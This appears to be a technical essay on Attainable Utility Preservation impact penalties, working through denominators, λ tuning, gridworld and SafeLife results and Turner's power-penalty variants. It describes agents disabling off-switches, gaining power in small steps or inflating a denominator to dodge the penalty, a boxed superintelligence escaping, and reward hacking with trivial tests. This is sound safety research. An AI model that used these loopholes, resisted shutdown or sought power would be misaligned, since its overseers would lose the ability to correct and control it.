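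The lowest useful λ depends on the level. In an invented version of Options, the auxiliary values total 200. The agent can wedge the crate on its first step, which permanently lowers the total to 180, and enter the goal on its sixth, or it can leave the crate alone and enter the goal on its eighth. At γ = 0.996, the faster route is worth about 0.0078 more in primary reward before penalties. Ignoring the small penalties for ordinary moves, the agent spares the crate when 0.1λ is more than 0.0078(1 − λ), which requires a λ above about 0.07. If wedging the crate lowered the total only to 198, λ would have to be above 0.44. A λ of 0.2 would therefore be high enough in the first case but too low in the second, though the upper limit is 1 in both.

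Dividing by the total does help in this example, for a reason the papers don't discuss. Without a denominator, wedging the crate has a penalty of 20, and ending the episode then has a penalty of 180, because only 180 of the total value is left. Ending it with the crate intact has a penalty of 200. Both routes have a total penalty of 200, so apart from discounting, wedging the crate adds nothing to the total. The agent leaves the crate intact and still finishes only if λ is between about 0.0040 and 0.0050. With the denominator, ending the episode has a scaled penalty of 1 however much value is left, so wedging the crate first increases the total penalty. The upper limit on λ is then about 14 times the lower one instead of 1.25 times.

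### The off-switch and the threshold

The limit at 1 can also make an agent look more cooperative than it is. In Correction, the one-step agent left its off-switch alone only when λ was above 1, and it did so because the goal was no longer worth reaching. The penalty for disabling the switch does not explain the change. In the researchers' two-step example, disabling the switch at once has a raw penalty of only 1, and the total under inaction is 249. The scaled penalty is about 0.004, so λ would have to be near 249 before this penalty alone outweighed a reward of 1.

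The nine-step agent passes for a better reason. It compares a future in which it is still on with one in which it is off, so disabling the switch has a scaled penalty of roughly 1. Entering the goal then adds another penalty of 1. By this rough estimate, which is not in the thesis, the return from disabling the switch and entering the goal is 1 − 2λ, which is positive only if λ is below 0.5. The default λ is 0.67, and the agent does not disable the switch. With λ at 0.3, it probably would.

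In later gridworld experiments, also in the thesis, the episode continued after the agent reached the goal, so the agent could collect the primary reward at many steps. To offset the extra reward, Turner multiplied the primary reward by 1 − γ, which makes it 0.004 per step. Turner also averaged the penalty over 20 auxiliary goals, used no Scale term, and set λ to 0.01. This λ is not directly comparable to the 0.67 in the 2019 version, where the penalty is divided by Scale. For example, suppose an action lowers the average auxiliary value from 200 to 180. In the later experiments, its weighted penalty is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, which exceeds the 0.08 in primary reward that a 20-step episode can offer. In the 2019 version, its weighted penalty is 0.67 × 0.1 = 0.067, compared with a goal reward of 1.

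### Adding a constant to the rewards

Dividing by the total removes the effect of multiplying the auxiliary rewards, but not the effect of adding a constant to them.

Suppose an auxiliary goal has a Q-value of 200 under inaction and an action lowers it by 20. The scaled penalty is 20/200 = 0.10. Now the designers add 1 to the goal's reward in every state. This doesn't change the best plan for the goal, but at γ = 0.996 it raises every Q-value by 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. The Q-value under inaction becomes 450, the change is still 20, and the scaled penalty falls to 20/450, about 0.044. This makes the agent less cautious, just as cutting λ by more than half would.

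Subtracting a constant has the opposite effect. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward lowers the Q-value to 75 and raises the scaled penalty to about 0.27, and subtracting 0.8 makes the denominator zero. Dividing by the impact of a reference action avoids this problem. Turner and colleagues' general aim is a penalty that is "roughly invariant" to the size of the Q-values.

The table shows the range of λ in which the robot of the vase example goes around the vase and still reaches the window.

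| Change to the example | No denominator | Divided by the auxiliary total |
|---|---|---|
| None (γ = 0.9) | 0.019 to 0.24 | 0.32 to 4.4 |
| Auxiliary rewards multiplied by 100 | 0.00019 to 0.0024 | 0.32 to 4.4 |
| 1 added to every auxiliary reward | 0.019 to 0.24 | 0.72 to 9.3 |
| γ raised to 0.996 | 0.00003 to 0.25 | 0.016 to 124 |

A λ of 1 works in every row of the right-hand column, but no single λ does so in the middle column. This supports using the denominator, although a larger constant would remove this advantage.

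An added constant does more damage when reaching the goal ends the episode. Ending the episode still has a scaled penalty of 1, because the agent loses the constant along with everything else, so the upper limit on λ stays at 1. The penalty for wedging the crate falls from 0.10 to 0.044, which raises the lower limit on λ from about 0.07 to 0.15. Changing λ can't restore the original ratio between the two penalties, because it scales both equally.

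Designers could avoid the problem by agreeing on a convention, such as setting the lowest possible reward for every auxiliary goal to 0. The experiments came close to this by drawing rewards between 0 and 1. Drawing them between 1 and 2 would have produced the same kinds of goals but a much weaker penalty for the crate at the same λ.

### Why the denominator must stay away from zero

An agent that learns by trial and error must calculate both the penalty and the denominator from estimates of its auxiliary Q-values. Turner and colleagues proved that the adjusted reward still converges to its correct value. Standard theory guarantees that the estimate of each auxiliary Q-value converges if the agent keeps trying every action and shrinks its learning steps at a suitable rate. The penalty is a sum of differences between these values, so it converges too.

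The fraction needs one more condition, because a small error in a small denominator causes a large error in the result. Let C be the smallest correct value of the denominator in any state, and B the largest correct sum of penalty and denominator. If the estimates of both are within e of their correct values, and e is smaller than C, the error in the adjusted reward is at most

λ · B · e / (C · (C − e))

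The agent can make this error arbitrarily small by improving its estimates if and only if C is above zero. With finitely many states, a denominator that is positive everywhere has a positive minimum, so strictly positive auxiliary rewards satisfy this condition.

The error that the agent can tolerate in the penalty and the denominator grows roughly with the square of C. If λ = 0.67, B = 400, and the adjusted reward must be correct to within 0.01, each may be off by about 1.5 when C is 200, but only by about 0.015 when C is 20. In the last step of the proof, bringing the AUP agent's final Q-values within some distance of their correct values requires an adjusted reward that is 2/(1 − γ) times as accurate, which is 500 times at γ = 0.996.

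The theorem applies to unlimited training and does not bound the errors before then. Suppose the correct totals are 199 for an action and 200 for inaction, which gives a scaled penalty of 0.005. Early in training, the agent may have estimated them at 15 and 5 because it has tried the action more often than waiting. The scaled penalty is then 10/5 = 2, and at λ = 0.67 the agent subtracts 1.34 for the harmless action, which is more than the reward for reaching the goal. If the estimates start at zero and the agent has not yet tried waiting, the scaling divides by zero.

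The 4,000 episodes of random movement limit the harm from such errors because the agent doesn't yet use the adjusted reward to choose its actions. But the right number of episodes depends on the level. *Attainable Utility Preservation*, the guide to the experiment's code, describes a larger conveyor-belt level in which the auxiliary Q-values need more than 4,000 episodes to settle. The variant that compares actions with the starting state shows its known fault of interfering with events around it only after those values settle, so a designer who tested it with the default training could have missed the fault.

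The denominator can be small even when the estimates are perfect. If the agent in the off-switch example waits until its last chance to disable the switch, doing nothing yields one more step of auxiliary reward, worth 1, while disabling the switch yields 250. The scaled penalty is 249/1 = 249. One step earlier, the scaled penalty for disabling it would have been about 0.004. An agent that gains reward by staying on should therefore disable the switch early, before inaction threatens its auxiliary goals. A fixed minimum for the denominator would reduce the penalty of 249 but would not raise the 0.004.

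### Raising the total

The definition of attainable utility limits how fast an agent could raise the total before doing damage, though the papers do not analyze this. The Q-values already include everything the agent could achieve later by the best available plan. If the agent can reach a better position in one step, the present total includes that position's value, discounted by one step. In a predictable world that the agent fully understands, with no negative rewards, the attainable utility for any goal can therefore grow by at most a factor of 1/γ per step. At γ = 0.996, this is 0.4% per step, so doubling the total takes at least 173 steps.

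The agent also incurs penalties while it raises the total. If each step raises its auxiliary values by 0.4% compared with waiting, the scaled penalties add up to about 0.7 by the time the total has doubled, before discounting. Every later change of a fixed size then has half the scaled penalty, so the preparation reduces the agent's overall penalty only if its remaining plans would otherwise have had scaled penalties of more than about 1.4 in total. A larger λ does not discourage the preparation, because λ multiplies the penalties for preparing and the later reductions equally.

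For most tasks this is not worthwhile. The total also cannot exceed 250 per goal at this γ. An agent that already averages 200 per goal can raise its total by at most a quarter, while one that averages 25 can raise it up to tenfold. The incentive is therefore strongest for an agent that starts with few options and has a long, disruptive task. In a 20-step gridworld the total can grow by at most about 8%, so the experiments were unlikely to reveal the problem.

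Learning can raise the total faster, and the agent may not be penalized for it. Suppose the values of the auxiliary goals total 600 and breaking a vase lowers the total by 20, for a scaled penalty of about 0.033. The agent then learns better methods for most of its other goals, and the total rises to 1,200. This improvement need not cause a penalty, because better estimates raise the value of acting and the value of waiting together. Breaking the vase still lowers the total by 20, but its scaled penalty is now about 0.017. Damage that halved the total would still have a scaled penalty of 0.5, but the agent becomes less careful about harm of a fixed size, such as harm to the few goals at which it has not improved.

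## Training without a denominator in SafeLife

The gridworlds have at most a few dozen states, so an agent can store a separate Q-value for every action in each of them. In 2020, Turner and colleagues applied AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of states, and used neural networks to estimate the Q-values instead. They also dropped the denominator. The penalty became the average change in the auxiliary Q-values, and λ multiplied it directly:

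R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ · (|Q₁(s,a) − Q₁(s,∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s,a) − Qₙ(s,∅)|) / n

In the main experiments, n was 1, so the penalty was a single raw difference. The researchers tuned their settings on one SafeLife task and reused them on three others, so the study tests whether an unscaled λ transfers.

### The game

SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends on how many of its neighbors are alive. SafeLife adds an agent that can move, do nothing, or create or destroy a cell next to it. In "append" tasks the agent earns reward for gray cells in blue areas, and in "prune" tasks it earns reward for removing red cells. The levels also contain fragile green patterns, which don't affect the primary reward. Some levels have spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

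The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with the arrangement that would have resulted without the agent. The agent never received this score. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one green pattern adds about 4.

A simpler penalty would count every cell that changes. *SafeLife*, a guide to the game by Partnership on AI, the nonprofit that released it, warns that an agent may neglect its task if this penalty is too large. The agent may also destroy the spawners to stop the random changes, so that the penalty itself causes a side effect.

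### One auxiliary goal from a compressed screen

In the gridworlds, each auxiliary goal gave every state its own random reward. A network would need far too much experience to learn Q-values for such a goal in SafeLife. Turner and colleagues instead had the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and used the screens it saw to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder compressed each screen to a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, another network learned the Q-values for that reward. The researchers then froze the Q-value network and trained the agent on R_AUP for 3.9 million steps.

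The compressed number has no obvious connection to green cells. The researchers suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the attainable utility for many goals at once, so a penalty based on almost any single goal will reflect some of the damage. In *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner expects more trouble with effects far from the agent, which may not change its auxiliary Q-values at all. The raw penalty would then be zero, and changing λ or the denominator would not increase it.

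The paper gives no reason for dropping the denominator, but the 2019 version would not have worked unchanged. The compressed number can be negative, so the total auxiliary value could be zero or negative. Adding a constant to the reward would keep the total positive, but the size of the constant would then affect how strict the penalty was.

Without a denominator, the penalty grows in proportion to the auxiliary rewards, as Turner and colleagues state in the version they submitted for review. The autoencoder may have limited this problem, although the researchers do not discuss it. Training usually pulls this type of autoencoder's compressed numbers toward an average of 0 and a spread of about 1. If it did so here, the auxiliary rewards had a similar range in every task before the researchers chose λ.

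A variant without the autoencoder offers similar evidence. Its auxiliary reward was a randomly weighted sum of the values in a shrunken image of the screen, and the researchers list a λ of 0.001 for it, a hundredth of the main agent's final value. A sum over many pixels can be much larger than a number near 1, which could explain the smaller λ.

### A λ that rises during training

While the agent trained on R_AUP, λ increased linearly from 0.001 to 0.1. The small early values let the agent learn its task before the penalty became important. The researchers warn that if λ were large from the start, the agent would not have time to adapt and would avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

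In the gridworlds, Turner had suggested the opposite, lowering λ until the agent became useful. Raising λ during training leaves the agent almost unpenalized while it is least competent, so it can do a lot of damage as it learns. This damage is harmless in a game but would matter on a factory floor, and the researchers acknowledge that their agent can still make expensive mistakes during training.

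### Results on four tasks

The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), without a penalty. The researchers tuned the settings on append-still-easy. The table gives the AUP agent's results relative to the comparison agent's.

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy (tuning task) | 27.8% | Higher |
| prune-still-easy | About 75% | About the same |
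| append-still (more green cells) | 63% | Lower |
| append-spawn (with spawners) | 39% | 111% |

A λ of 0.1 transferred to some extent, since it reduced side effects on all four tasks and never stopped the agent from working. But it did not suit every task equally well. On prune-still-easy, the agent lost no reward and still caused three quarters of the unpenalized agent's damage, so a larger λ might have been better. On append-still, it earned less reward than the unpenalized agent and took longer, about 780 steps per episode instead of 472, yet still caused 63% of the damage. A smaller λ there would probably have increased both reward and damage, and a larger one would have reduced both.

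The append-spawn result is also a weaker test of transfer than it looks. Agents for that task first trained for two million steps on append-still-easy, the task on which the researchers had chosen λ. All four tasks also shared the factors most likely to change the size of a raw penalty: the game, the discount factor of 0.97, the number of auxiliary goals and the method of producing an auxiliary reward. The study therefore shows that an unscaled λ can still work when the task and level change, but gives little evidence about whether it would work if the units changed.

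The researchers trained and evaluated each agent on the same eight levels. On append-still-easy, with λ rising to 0.1, the penalized agent had 52% of the unpenalized agent's side effects and 98% of its reward. When they used a new level in every episode, with λ still rising to 0.1, the figures were 78% and 81%. They speculate that one number cannot encode so many levels well, which would make the auxiliary reward noisy. With a code of 16 numbers, reward in the new-level runs matched the unpenalized agent's, but side effects stayed at 78%.

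The 52% also shows how uncertain the 27.8% in the table is, since both figures come from the same task with the same main settings. The two experiments used different sets of runs, and the researchers averaged the last 100 episodes to get the 52%. Turner's web page on the study reports a lot of variation between sets of randomly generated levels. It also lists as an open question why AUP did so much better on append-spawn than on prune-still-easy, which seems easier.

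### Raising the final λ

The researchers repeated the append-still-easy experiment with larger final values of λ. The last column, calculated from their results, is the side-effect score divided by the reward.

| Final λ | Side-effect score | Reward | Side effects per unit of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 | 0.135 |
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 | 0.071 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 | 0.082 |
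| 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 | 0.106 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 | – |

At 0.1, the agent did nearly all of its task with about half the damage. At higher values, damage fell mainly because the agent did less, and it did more damage per unit of reward than at 0.1. At 5, the agent no longer moved. The useful range, in which the agent keeps most of its reward, therefore ended between 0.1 and 0.5. The sweep included no values below 0.1, so it does not show where that range began.

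λ still depended on the number of auxiliary goals, although averaging should have made it independent. The reward was 29.6 with two goals, 9.6 with four and 0.2 with eight. Despite its low reward, the agent with eight goals had a side-effect score of 1.27.

Errors in the learned Q-values are a more likely cause of this collapse than the size of the true penalties. The autoencoder still produced only one number in these runs, so by the paper's description every auxiliary reward was that number or a fraction of it. Eight such goals should give an average true penalty no larger than one goal does. With errors in the Q-values, however, harmless actions can keep a substantial penalty, because the formula takes absolute values before averaging and an overestimate for one goal does not cancel an underestimate for another. The result surprised the researchers, who did not explain it.

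### Why 0.1 and 0.67 are not comparable

The λ of 0.67 in the 2019 gridworlds multiplied a difference expressed as a fraction of the total auxiliary value, while the λ of 0.1 in SafeLife multiplied a raw difference. Suppose the average auxiliary Q-value under inaction is 200, which is plausible in a gridworld at γ = 0.996. A scaled λ of 0.67 then has the same effect as an unscaled λ of 0.67/200, or about 0.003. If the average were 6.7, the equivalent unscaled λ would be 0.1.

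The task rewards from which the penalty was subtracted also differed. A gridworld agent earned 1 for reaching its goal, while the unpenalized SafeLife agent earned about 31 per episode on append-still-easy. It is therefore a coincidence that agents stopped working at a λ slightly above 1 in the gridworlds and somewhere between 1 and 5 in SafeLife. The gridworld limit follows from the denominator and the goal reward of 1, but no similar calculation predicts the SafeLife limit.

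### What the reviewers asked

The paper Turner and colleagues submitted had a section of theorems under headings such as "Movement penalties are small". A reviewer asked what "small" meant. The theorem guaranteed a penalty below 1 only when the agent could move between the two outcomes in one step with certainty. Otherwise the only limit was 1/(1 − γ), which, as the reviewer pointed out, is at least 20 when γ is above 0.95. At SafeLife's 0.97 it is about 33. Turner and colleagues also described penalties for changes in power as large, but their theorem did not show that its lower bound was a large number.

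The final review of the paper by Turner and colleagues passed on a suggestion to cut the theory section, and the published version omits it. A more graded result remains in the appendix. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, their attainable utilities differ by at most

(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

for rewards between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.97 the limit is 1 for a change that takes one step to undo, about 4.7 for five steps and about 15 for twenty. This gives "small" a meaning in terms of reversibility, but the limit still grows in proportion to the range of the auxiliary rewards.

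Another reviewer was surprised that a larger λ sometimes led to more side effects, and asked the researchers to check and explain this. The reviewer also noticed that the default agent's side-effect score was about 0 in the sweep but clearly higher in its learning curve. The researchers replied that the sweep showed only the last episode, while the curve showed a rolling average. They did not separately explain the uneven effect of λ.

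The published sweep averages 100 episodes in each of 15 runs, and its side-effect scores fall steadily as λ rises. So the earlier irregularity was probably noise, though the researchers also raised the lowest λ from 0.01 to 0.1. Append-still-easy has no spawners, so the irregularity can't have come from agents destroying them to quiet the level. The new measurements also weakened the main claim. In the submitted version, the default agent earned 117% of the unpenalized agent's reward with no side effects. In the published version, it earned 98% with just over half of the unpenalized agent's side effects.

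### Reward and what a network learns

Turner later added a caution to the SafeLife study's web page, calling it a misconception to treat reward functions as "specifying goals". In Turner's view, reward often works more like a learning rate for each piece of experience, because it determines how strongly that experience changes the network. PPO makes actions more likely when they led to more reward than expected, and less likely when they led to less. A network trained on R_AUP may therefore develop a habit of walking around green patterns without ever aiming to maximize R_AUP.

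This limits what the earlier formulas can establish. The ban on actions that exceed the impact budget and the incentive to inflate a denominator both depend on the agent picking the plan with the highest adjusted reward. A trained network may miss a loophole that would raise its adjusted reward because it never encountered the loophole in training. It may also break something in an unfamiliar level even though the penalty would outweigh any gain. The formulas still describe which behavior the training reinforces, and they apply more directly to a program that searches for the best plan.

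On SafeLife's append-spawn task, the AUP agent earned 11% more primary reward than the unpenalized agent, which would be impossible if the unpenalized agent maximized that reward perfectly. The researchers suggest that the penalty may have guided the learning process. Raising λ during training also makes sense only for a learner, since a perfect planner would respond only to the final value. Reward fell to 12.1 at a λ of 0.5, perhaps because the task was no longer worth the penalty or because the agent failed to learn it under the penalty.

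### Later work

Turner's 2022 thesis reprints the SafeLife study with the same unscaled formula. In 2026, Overman and Bayati restate AUP with a state-dependent denominator and suggest using the total auxiliary value as that denominator. But no SafeLife or other deep-learning study between 2022 and 2026 appears to have restored the denominator. A direct test would train agents with and without one, change γ or the range of the auxiliary reward, and check which agents still behaved well at the old λ.

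## Dividing by the agent's attainable primary reward

The SafeLife study tested AUP on networks that learned by trial and error. Also in 2020, Turner asked whether the formula would restrain a planner capable enough to find any loophole in it. Turner started with a single auxiliary goal, survival, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is switched on. Survival is a good stand-in for power because gathering resources, avoiding shutdown and taking over the world all make it easier. The penalty was the change in attainable survival reward, divided by the survival reward attainable under inaction.

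A very capable agent could still get around this penalty. Turner imagined a machine that steps in whenever the agent pursues survival for its own sake, and keeps the agent's survival prospects at their original level. Attainable survival would then stay the same however much power the agent gained for its real task, so the penalty would be zero.

### Replacing the auxiliary goal with R

Turner's first change was to use the agent's primary reward function, R, in place of the auxiliary one:

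R(s,a) − λ · |Q_R(s,a) − Q_R(s,∅)| / Q_R(s,∅)

Q_R is the agent's attainable utility for its primary reward, R. Turner argued that an agent seeks power to collect more R, so the penalty should apply when the agent becomes better able to collect R. The watching machine no longer helps the agent avoid the penalty, because any increase in its attainable R is penalized.

This change removes much of AUP's protection against ordinary side effects. Damage to things that R leaves out affects how much value the agent can attain for random auxiliary goals, but not for R. In the earlier vase example, the robot's reward depends only on reaching the window, so breaking the vase now adds nothing to the penalty. A critic of the proposal described an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory. The formula would penalize the AI for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at its task, but not for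 letting a virus escape and start a pandemic that left its future reward unchanged.

Turner agreed that this version would do poorly in settings like SafeLife. It was meant for very capable agents and relied on a conjecture that badly specified goals lead to catastrophe mainly because they give agents a reason to seek power. The critic doubted the conjecture, since a pandemic or an accidental nuclear war can happen without anyone taking over the world. About a year later, Turner wrote that penalizing average gains across auxiliary goals seemed to create more sensible incentives than penalizing gains in the agent's own goal.

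### An upper bound on penalized reward

The agent maximizes the penalized reward, R_AUP, rather than R. It might therefore seem able to become much better at collecting R_AUP without its attainable R rising. Turner replied that attainable R is a ceiling. The penalty only subtracts, so any plan earns at most as much R_AUP as R, and no plan earns more R than the best one. In every state, therefore,

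V*_AUP(s) ≤ V*_R(s)

Turner noted that attainable R_AUP can still rise as far as attainable R, but did not think this was a serious problem. If attainable R is 0.8 and attainable R_AUP is 0.3, the agent could gain up to 0.5 by finding ways to avoid penalties, without changing attainable R.

The bound also applies to the level of attainable R, whereas the penalty measures the difference between acting and waiting. If an agent has started a factory that expands by itself, its attainable R grows equally whether it acts or waits, so that growth does not add to the penalty.

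### Leaving out immediate reward

A Q-value includes the reward for the action itself:

Q_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · V*_R(after a)

V*_R(after a) is the expected optimal value, for R, of the state that the action leads to. The first formula therefore penalizes an agent for earning reward. In a hypothetical example, a robot earns 1 each time it presses a lever and nothing when it waits, and γ is 0.9. Its optimal value is always 10. Pressing has a Q-value of 1 + 9 = 10 and waiting has a Q-value of 9, so each press incurs a penalty of λ/9, even though pressing doesn't change how much reward the robot can earn later. If λ is above 9, the penalty is larger than the reward for pressing, so the robot stops pressing the lever.

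Turner wanted to penalize only the gain in power, so the second change removes immediate reward from the comparison:

R(s,a) − λ · |V*_R(after a) − V*_R(after ∅)| / Q_R(s,∅)

The robot's optimal value is 10 whether it presses or waits, so the penalty for pressing is now zero for any λ.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if short-sighted pursuit of R is safe, because the formula no longer penalizes reward that the agent collects in a single step. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each paperclip, and someone wheels past a bicycle that it could melt down into 50 paperclips at once. The bicycle will be gone by the next step, so the robot can earn the same reward later whether it melts the bicycle or waits, and it earns 50 with no penalty. If the bicycle were parked there for good, melting it would use up a future opportunity, and the formula would penalize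 that loss because it still counts decreases.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about Hubinger's condition, although it does not test AUP. Its method trains an agent to maximize only the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA did not learn this trick, and its code did better on high-quality tests that it never saw.

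The method does not prevent harmful single actions that earn a high reward. The researchers give the example of a chatbot that tells users what they already believe. Short-sightedness removes the incentive to set up a later exploit, but R must still be right about each individual step. This requirement is stricter for longer steps. If one action is "run the factory for a day", a whole day's damage can come with the immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that very long or consequential single steps are hard to evaluate.

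### Zero and negative values

The denominator must again be positive. Turner and colleagues set this condition for the auxiliary total, and Overman and Bayati repeat it. Designers can easily meet it for auxiliary goals because they can invent those goals freely. But the primary reward comes from the task, and many tasks give no reward until the end or subtract a little for every step.

If attainable R under inaction is close to zero, the penalty becomes very large. Raising attainable R from 0.001 to 0.1 gives a penalty of 99λ, while the same gain starting from 0.5 gives about 0.2λ. This strictness is useful when attainable R is low because the agent is about to be switched off, but it could stop a new agent from taking its first useful steps. The fraction is undefined when attainable R under inaction is zero.

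If a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it finishes, its attainable primary reward is negative. Dividing by that reward turns the penalty into a bonus, as a negative auxiliary total would. R_AUP can then exceed R, so the upper bound fails.

Designers could add a constant to R to keep it positive, but this weakens the penalty, just as it does with auxiliary rewards. If reaching the goal ends the task, the constant also gives the agent a reason to delay finishing.

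The denominator also creates a problem with units, which Turner does not discuss. Once the penalty uses R, it is already in the same units as the reward. Without a denominator, multiplying R by 10 would multiply both terms by 10 and leave the agent's behavior unchanged. Dividing by Q_R makes the penalty a unitless fraction, so the designers must again multiply λ by 10 to compensate, an adjustment the division was supposed to make unnecessary.

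### A weaker penalty for a more able agent

Turner himself objected that this denominator grows with the agent's ability. If the most reward anyone could attain is 1 and there is no discounting, an action that raises the agent's attainable primary reward from 0.5 to 0.9 incurs a penalty of λ × 0.4/0.5 = 0.8λ. An action that raises it from 0.9 to 0.99 incurs a penalty of only λ × 0.09/0.9 = 0.1λ.

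Turner thought the second gain was more dangerous. An agent might get from 0.5 to 0.9 by making itself more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions. By then it has used up the easy improvements, and getting from 0.9 to 0.99 probably involves taking power away from people. The second gain is larger when measured as a share of the remaining distance to 1, at 90% compared with 80% for the first.

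The numerator may also be small for a highly capable agent. Turner concluded from earlier debates about confining AI systems that locking a superintelligence in a box would barely reduce what it could attain, since it would probably escape. If it could attain 0.98 from inside the box and 0.99 outside, the penalty for leaving would be only about 0.01λ. Turner therefore replaced this denominator with the amount the agent loses by doing nothing.

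### Gaining ability in small steps

Because the denominator rises with each gain, an agent may be able to reduce its total penalty by gaining ability gradually. The following calculation, which is not in Turner's proposal, again ignores discounting. It assumes that the agent collects no reward along the way, that it keeps each gain if it then waits, and that each value reflects only the abilities the agent has at that point.

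| Route from 0.5 to 0.99 | Calculation | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.49/0.5 | 0.98λ |
| Two steps, through 0.9 | 0.4/0.5 + 0.09/0.9 | 0.90λ |
| Ten steps of equal proportion | 10 × (1.98^0.1 − 1) | 0.71λ |
| Very many tiny steps | ln(0.99/0.5) | 0.68λ |

The logarithm appears because a tiny gain dv from a level v incurs a penalty of λ · dv/v, and the fractions dv/v add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the final level to the starting level. With a constant denominator, all four routes would have the same total penalty.

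The saving here is at most about 30%, but it is much larger for an agent that starts with little attainable reward. Going from 0.01 to 0.99 incurs a penalty of 98λ in one step but only about 4.6λ in tiny steps. Discounting makes slow routes less attractive because they delay the reward. At γ = 0.996, the ten-step route loses about 3.5% of the reward to its nine extra steps, so it is still better than the direct route when λ is above roughly 0.13.

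The agent must also keep its gains while it waits. If attainable R fell back to 0.5 whenever the agent paused, the agent would be penalized for the difference between 0.99 and 0.5 at the second step of the two-step route. That penalty would be 0.98λ, for a total of 1.78λ, and the direct route would be better.

The assumption about later gains departs from the definition of attainable utility, which includes everything the agent could reach by the best available plan. An agent that foresaw the whole two-step route would already value the halfway point at 0.99. Its first step would incur the full 0.98λ penalty, so splitting the route would not reduce the total. Splitting helps only agents whose value estimates cover just the near future. A network trained by trial and error could learn to take small steps in this way without planning to avoid the penalty.

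### An agent that foresees its gains

Perfect foresight prevents the step-splitting trick but can make the penalty almost meaningless. One commenter observed that an optimal agent in a fully predictable world never changes its beliefs about how much it can attain, so it never registers a gain in power. The formula can then measure only what the agent would lose by waiting.

How small this is can be calculated for a world in which waiting changes nothing and earns nothing. Every step of the best plan that brings no immediate reward then has the same penalty:

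λ · (1 − γ)/γ²

The penalty is about 0.12λ at γ = 0.9 and 0.004λ at γ = 0.996. It is the same for a step toward a tool shelf as for switching on a machine that doubles the agent's output, because the agent's attainable R already included the machine.

Suppose the lever robot can spend one step throwing a switch, after which each press earns 2 instead of 1. At γ = 0.996, its optimal value is 500 after throwing the switch and 0.996 × 500 = 498 before. Dividing the difference of 2 by the Q-value for waiting, about 496, gives a penalty of about 0.004λ for throwing the switch. Pressing the lever forever without throwing the switch would earn 250, so the robot would throw it unless λ were above about 60,000.

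## Dividing by what the agent loses by doing nothing

Dividing by attainable primary reward makes the penalty weakest for the most capable agent. In the same 2020 proposal, Turner therefore replaced that denominator with

V*(s) − Q(s,∅)

where both values are for the primary reward R. This is the cost of one step of inaction, or how much primary reward the agent expects to lose if it waits for a step and then follows the best plan.

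Turner also stopped counting decreases. Penalizing losses made sense for auxiliary goals, but many cautious plans involve giving up some attainable R, and Turner did not want to discourage them. The final formula is

R(s,a) − λ · max(V*(after a) − V*(after ∅), 0) / (V*(s) − Q(s,∅))

where max(x, 0) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The agent can now use up a one-time source of reward without a penalty. A robot that melts a permanently parked bicycle into paperclips only lowers its attainable R, so this version no longer restrains it.

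The new denominator fixes two faults of the old one. First, it cannot be negative, because waiting is one of the agent's options and V*(s) is the value of the best option. Second, adding a constant to every reward changes V*(s) and Q(s,∅) equally, so the penalty stays the same as long as the agent cannot end the task. But the ratio has no units, so designers must still adjust λ whenever they rescale R.

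### Small gains by a capable agent

The table applies both denominators to the gains from Turner's objection, with the boxed superintelligence in the last row. It assumes that the agent has only one chance at each gain and loses it by waiting, and it ignores discounting.

| Attainable R after waiting | Attainable R after acting | Penalty with attainable R as denominator | Penalty with the loss from waiting as denominator |
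|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8λ | 0.4/0.4 = 1λ |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.1λ | 0.09/0.09 = 1λ |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01λ | 0.01/0.01 = 1λ |

The penalty also stays large when the agent can still take the opportunity later. In the earlier lever example at γ = 0.996, throwing the switch that doubles the robot's reward raises attainable R from 498 to 500, and waiting for a step first loses 1.992. The penalty for throwing the switch is now 2λ/1.992, or about 1.004λ, instead of 0.004λ. The robot leaves the switch alone if λ is above about 247, whereas under the earlier formula λ had to be about 60,000.

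But the penalty no longer reflects the size of the gain either. Every row of the table gives the same result because the agent takes the best available action, and the formula compares an action only with that best action. Suppose the agent can gain 1 by repairing a tool. The penalty for the repair is about λ if that is the best thing the agent could do, but about 0.01λ if another action would gain 100 but only at that moment.

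### When the penalty exceeds λ

Turner describes the penalty as generally at most λ, which is nearly right. If the best action and waiting bring the same immediate reward, waiting loses γ times the difference between V* after the best action and V* after waiting. The numerator is the same difference without the factor γ, so the ratio is 1/γ. The penalty for the best action is then λ/γ, which is 1.004λ at γ = 0.996 and 1.11λ at γ = 0.9.

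No action can have a Q-value above V*(s), and this gives a general limit on the ratio:

(1/γ) · (1 + (R(s,∅) − R(s,a)) / (V*(s) − Q(s,∅)))

The ratio can exceed 1/γ only if the action earns less immediate reward than waiting does. This happens when an agent gives up reward now to become more able later.

In an invented example, a machine earns 1 per step while a robot stands by. The robot can stop the machine for one step and install a part that raises its earnings to 1.2 per step. At γ = 0.9, attainable R is 12 after the installation and 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 before it. If the robot first waits one step, it gets 1 + 0.9 × 10.8 = 10.72, so waiting loses only 0.08. Installing the part raises attainable R by 12 − 10.8 = 1.2, and dividing this gain by the loss from waiting gives a penalty of λ × 1.2/0.08 = 15λ.

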